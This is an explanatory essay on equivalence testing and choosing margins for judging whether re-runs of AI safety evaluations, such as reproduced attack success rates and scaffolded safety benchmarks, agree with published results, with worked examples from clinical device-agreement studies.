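With large samples, a difference can be statistically significant even when it is too small to matter. With 10,000 prompts in each run, rates of 80% and 78.5% differ significantly (p < 0.01), though few people would act on a gap of 1.5 points.

Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* makes the same criticism of language model research, where papers often report "we observed no effect" instead of testing whether two measurement conditions agree.

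### Two one-sided tests

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the two results differ by at least the margin unless the data rule this out. The usual version is a pair of one-sided tests, which pharmacologists adopted to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

For a margin of 3 points, the team runs two tests. The first calculates how likely a difference as low as the observed one would be if the true difference were +3 or more. The second calculates how likely a difference as high as the observed one would be if the true difference were −3 or less. If both probabilities are below 5%, the team can conclude that the true difference lies between −3 and +3. It reports the larger p-value because both tests have to succeed.

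Fang and colleagues did not run an equivalence test on their thirty attacks, but their published rates are enough to calculate one. The bias is +0.26 points, with a standard error of 1.50. The two test statistics for a margin of 3 points are:

(0.26 − 3)/1.50 = −1.83 (p = 0.04)

(0.26 + 3)/1.50 = 2.17 (p = 0.02)

Both p-values are below 0.05, so the bias passes. With a margin of 2 points, they are 0.13 and 0.07, and the bias fails.

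A confidence interval gives the same answer with less arithmetic. Each test allows a 5% error at one end, so the matching interval is 90%, and it runs from −2.3 to +2.8 points. The result passes any margin that contains the whole interval. Both verdicts stay the same if we use the paper's printed differences instead of its rates.

The pass at 3 points is fragile because it depends on the one-sided repairs. Without them, the interval would have reached about −4 even if the scatter had not increased.

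Even if the system had no bias, a study of thirty attacks with this much scatter would meet a 3-point margin only about one time in four. For an 80% chance of passing, a team would need about 65 attacks with a 3-point margin or about 145 with a 2-point margin.

### A safety study with a margin set in advance

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) publicly registered a 2-point margin before collecting data. The study tested whether safety scores change when a model runs inside a scaffold (software that organises the model's work). Like a re-run, it compared the same test items under two conditions, though it was not a reproduction of published results. Six models gave 60,112 scored responses to questions on social bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

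Gringras compared direct questioning with three scaffolds. ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer. Map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines their answers. Gringras chose 2 points as the smallest difference that could affect a decision to deploy a model, and noted that this was smaller than the spread between models.

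On average across models and benchmarks, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the share of safe responses by 0.8 points. Both differences were statistically significant but within the margin. Map-reduce lowered the share by 7.3 points, partly because it removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions before passing the parts on.

A significance test and an equivalence test together have four possible outcomes, and the scaffolds and the thirty attacks supply an example of each.

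| Result | Margin | Confidence interval | Significantly different from zero? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias of the thirty attacks | ±3 | −2.3 to +2.8 (90%) | No | Yes |
| ReAct scaffold | ±2 | −1.2 to −0.3 (90%) | Yes | Yes |
| Map-reduce scaffold | ±2 | −8.1 to −6.4 (95%) | Yes | No |
| Bias of the thirty attacks | ±2 | −2.3 to +2.8 (90%) | No | Undetermined |

Researchers misreport the last row as agreement more often than any other. Its data are compatible with no bias, but also with a bias larger than the margin.

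### A margin for the mean and a margin for each result

Across the 30 attacks, the difference between reproduced and published success rates is within a 3-point margin only on average. Individual re-runs differed from the published rate by up to 20 points, and only 13 of the 30 came within 3 points of it. The margin would need to be about 17 points to contain the limits of agreement, or 22 to allow for the uncertainty in those limits. The data therefore support the claim that the system shifts success rates by less than 3 points on average, though a single re-run can only be expected to land, usually, within about 20 points of the original.

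Gringras's averages hide similar variation. Only 4 of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark passed the equivalence test with a 2-point margin. The other eight did not necessarily all differ by more than 2 points, because a test can also fail when there is too little data. The multi-agent scaffold passed overall, but it lowered the pooled score by 3.9 points for both GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 and raised it by 3.8 for Llama 4. Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by 0.4 points, but Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8.

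Medical measurements can also agree on average but differ substantially in individual cases. *Predictors of the accuracy of pulse-contour cardiac index* compares two ways of measuring blood flow from the heart, adjusted for body size. The average difference was close to zero in both groups of patients, but 85 of 594 individual comparisons (14.3%) differed by at least 20%.

The right margin depends on how people will use the re-run. A company that only wants the average success rate over a large set of attacks can set a margin for the mean. Someone who wants to use the reproduced version of ISA, which came out 16 points low, needs a margin for each result. Anyone who claims agreement should state the size of the margin and whether it applies to the mean or to each result.

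### How clinical fields fix limits in advance

Some medical societies publish criteria that a new instrument has to meet. For instruments that measure pressure inside the abdomen, the World Society of Abdominal Compartment Syndrome requires a bias of at most 1 mmHg, a standard deviation of the differences of at most 2 mmHg, and limits of agreement within ±4 mmHg. The percentage error, which is half the width of the limits of agreement divided by the mean pressure, must be at most 25%.

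A device with a bias of 1 mmHg and a standard deviation of 2 mmHg would just meet the first two requirements but fail the third, because its limits of agreement would be about −2.9 and +4.9 mmHg.

Al-Abassi, Al Saadi and Ahmed (2018), in *Is intra-bladder pressure measurement a reliable indicator for raised intra-abdominal pressure?*, applied the criteria to a catheter in the bladder, which is easier to place than one in the abdomen. They took 388 pairs of readings from 21 surgical patients. The bias was −0.1 mmHg, the standard deviation was 1.4, and the limits were −2.8 and +2.6, so the catheter comfortably met the first three criteria. They concluded that agreement was good, but did not report the percentage error, which I calculate from their figures as about 33%, above the 25% allowed. *Continuous intra-gastral monitoring of intra-abdominal pressure in critically ill children* lists all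 four criteria as targets beside its results, so readers can easily see if one has not been reported.

A safety team could set its requirements in the same form, with one maximum for bias and another for the limits of agreement. If it required a bias within 3 points and limits within ±10 points, the results for the thirty attacks would meet the first requirement but not the second.

For cardiac output, the volume of blood the heart pumps each minute, researchers mainly use a percentage error of 30% as the limit for acceptable agreement. *Cardiac Output Monitoring* (Odor, Bampoe and Cecconi, 2017) explains how this limit was derived. The standard method, which tracks a temperature change in the blood, has an error of about ±20%. If a new device is equally precise, the two errors combine to √(20² + 20²), or 28.3%, which researchers round up to 30%. A device that meets the limit should therefore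 be about as precise as the standard method.

The argument fails if the reference method is more precise than assumed. If its error is only 5%, a new method with an error of almost 28% would still pass. Odor and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the precision of the reference method in each study. *Accuracy and precision of calibrated arterial pulse contour analysis* did so and found errors below 3% for the reference method and below 18% for the new one, a difference the combined figure would not have shown.

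Other researchers consider 30% too strict. *Comparison of noninvasive cardiac output and stroke volume measurements* argues for 42%, on the grounds that the reference error in ordinary clinical conditions is nearer 30%. Others have proposed 45%. The choice affects how to judge the results of *Agreement of minimally invasive pulse wave analysis* (Flick, Müller and colleagues, 2026), which pooled 92 studies of devices that estimate blood flow from the pulse. The average bias for cardiac output was only −0.1 litres a minute, but the percentage error was 44.0%, which fails at 30% and 42% and passes at 45%. Its confidence interval, from 38.2% to 49.8%, is entirely above 30% but includes both 42% and 45%.

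Safety researchers should not copy the percentage error itself, because the same data could pass easily or fail badly depending on how it is calculated. For the thirty attacks, the error is 19% if calculated from success rates and 101% if calculated from the share of requests that the models resisted. The coefficient of variation has the same problem. Researchers can still copy the reasoning behind the percentage error, which is to use the expected error of the original measurement to help set the limit for the new one.

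### What Inspect Evals requires

Inspect Evals has no comparable numerical limit on how large an acceptable discrepancy can be. Under its *Benchmark Implementation Methodology*, contributors who re-implement a benchmark should compare their results with the paper's in a small table that lists the model, the score and the difference. They should also document "acceptable discrepancies", such as minor differences due to prompt formatting or randomness. The guide recommends reporting standard errors or confidence intervals, and repeating runs where feasible.

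The project is more specific about cost. According to Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md*, a set of instructions for AI coding agents, a report should cover the full dataset or $5 of computing per model, whichever is cheaper. It should include three models from at least two providers, preferably ones that can be used to check whether the evaluation replicates the original paper. If $5 buys fewer than 20 samples, or fewer than three for each meaningful subcategory, the agent must warn the contributor that the budget is too small. The project's *Evaluation Checklist* for new submissions also includes an evaluation report.

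These are sensible rules for finding bugs with little compute, but 20 samples cannot establish close agreement. At a success rate of 80%, a 90% interval from 20 prompts extends almost 15 points either way. A re-run could not pass a 10-point margin even if it matched the paper exactly and the published rate had no error.

The next table shows roughly how many prompts each run needs for an 80% chance of passing if the true rates are equal. The middle column assumes each run uses new prompts and has a rate near 80%. The last column assumes both runs use the same prompts and 10% of the labels change by chance.

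| Margin | New prompts | Same prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 270 | 90 |
| ±5 points | 1,100 | 340 |
| ±3 points | 3,000 | 950 |
| ±2 points | 6,900 | 2,100 |

A single re-run with the usual 100 to 500 prompts can rarely show agreement within a margin smaller than 5 points. The *FORTRESS* re-run scored just 0.9 points below the published result, but its 90% interval would fit only within a margin of more than 9 points.

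Sample size also limits which margins capability researchers can test. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) uses a 2-point margin for 1,037 practice questions from the American law school admission test. It omits an equivalence test for an official exam because the exam's 77 questions are too few for that margin.

### Deriving a margin from a decision

The best reason for a margin is that a larger difference would change what somebody does. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from back pain treatment. Patients mark their pain on a 100 mm line, and researchers treat 9 mm as the smallest important difference because patients begin to say they feel slightly better at that point.

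A safety evaluation may be used to decide whether to release a model. Suppose a developer has promised to release a model only if attacks succeed less than 5% of the time, and the published rate is 3%. A rise of 2 points would reverse the decision, so the upper margin has to be below 2 points. With a margin of 3 points, a re-run could count as agreeing with the original even if the true rate were above the limit.

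If the published rate were 4.8%, the margin would have to be below 0.2 points, which no ordinary test set could support. The developer would do better to test directly whether the rate is below 5%. If the true rate is 3%, about 630 prompts would give an 80% chance of showing that it is below 5%.

When the purpose is to rank models, the margin depends on the gap between them. GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B were 3.1 points apart on average over the thirty attacks. If a re-run can move the two rates in opposite directions, each has to stay within about 1.5 points to preserve their order. Qwen3-14B and GPT-5.1 were 41.9 points apart, so a margin of 20 points would be enough for that pair. If both rates are likely to move together, as they might under a more lenient judge, it is better to set the margin on the change in the gap rather than on each rate.

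*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a similar argument to justify a 5-point margin for comparing eight models with similar scores. Another group of models differed from these eight by 30 to 48 points, so a 5-point difference would hardly matter to someone choosing between the groups, though it could matter to someone choosing among the eight.

The margin need not be the same in both directions. A reproduced attack that is too weak may lead a developer to release an unsafe model, while one that is too strong is more likely to cause unnecessary work on safeguards. Suppose a team considers each point of understatement three times as bad as a point of overstatement. If it can tolerate a reproduced result 6 points above the original, it should tolerate one only 2 points below.

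The bias of the thirty attacks narrowly fails this asymmetric margin, because its 90% interval extends down to −2.3. It would pass a margin of −3 to +9, which has the same ratio. For refusal rates on harmful requests, the upper limit should be the stricter one, because a refusal rate that is too high makes the model look safer.

A team that cares only about understatement can drop the upper limit and run a single one-sided test. It should then report that it has ruled out a serious shortfall, not that the two results agree.

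### The objection that margins are arbitrary

The thirty attacks pass with a margin of 3 points but fail with a margin of 2, and nobody can prove that 3 is the right choice. Critics can reasonably say that the verdict depends on a made-up number.

Fixing the margin beforehand prevents a team from choosing one that its results happen to pass, though the margin may still be wrong. A reviewer of *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on the internal activity of language models that use tools, suggested a margin of 7 points after the main results were known. All five comparisons passed, but the paper calls the test exploratory because the margin came late and nobody had established that 7 points was negligible in practice.

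A team can avoid choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one that its data would pass. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests what language models can report about their own computation, does this for that stated reason. For the thirty attacks, the smallest passing margin is 2.8 points. Readers can compare that with the margin their own decision requires.

Every dataset passes if the margin is wide enough, so the smallest passing margin does not by itself show that two results agree. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of what happens when a judge model is updated, therefore treats such figures only as limits on how large an effect could be. One of its replications could exclude only effects larger than about 0.43 standard deviations, and the paper calls that result inconclusive.

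Tying the margin to measurement noise also makes the choice less personal. *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) tests whether a patient's style of language affects an AI system's diagnosis. Its margin for answer similarity was about three times the width of the interval for the model's run-to-run variation. This rule is easy to state in advance, but it allows larger differences for noisier evaluations. A team that used fewer prompts would get a wider margin and could pass with a difference that a more careful team would have to report as disagreement.

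When neither theory nor practice suggests a margin, Lakens accepts that researchers may have to base one on their available resources. A finding of equivalence then shows only that the difference is smaller than the researchers were able or willing to look for. Anyone who cares about a smaller difference can set a narrower margin and run a larger study. Lakens therefore recommends stating the margin in any abstract that reports equivalence. For the thirty re-runs, "equivalent within 3 points on average" would be much more informative than "high fidelity".
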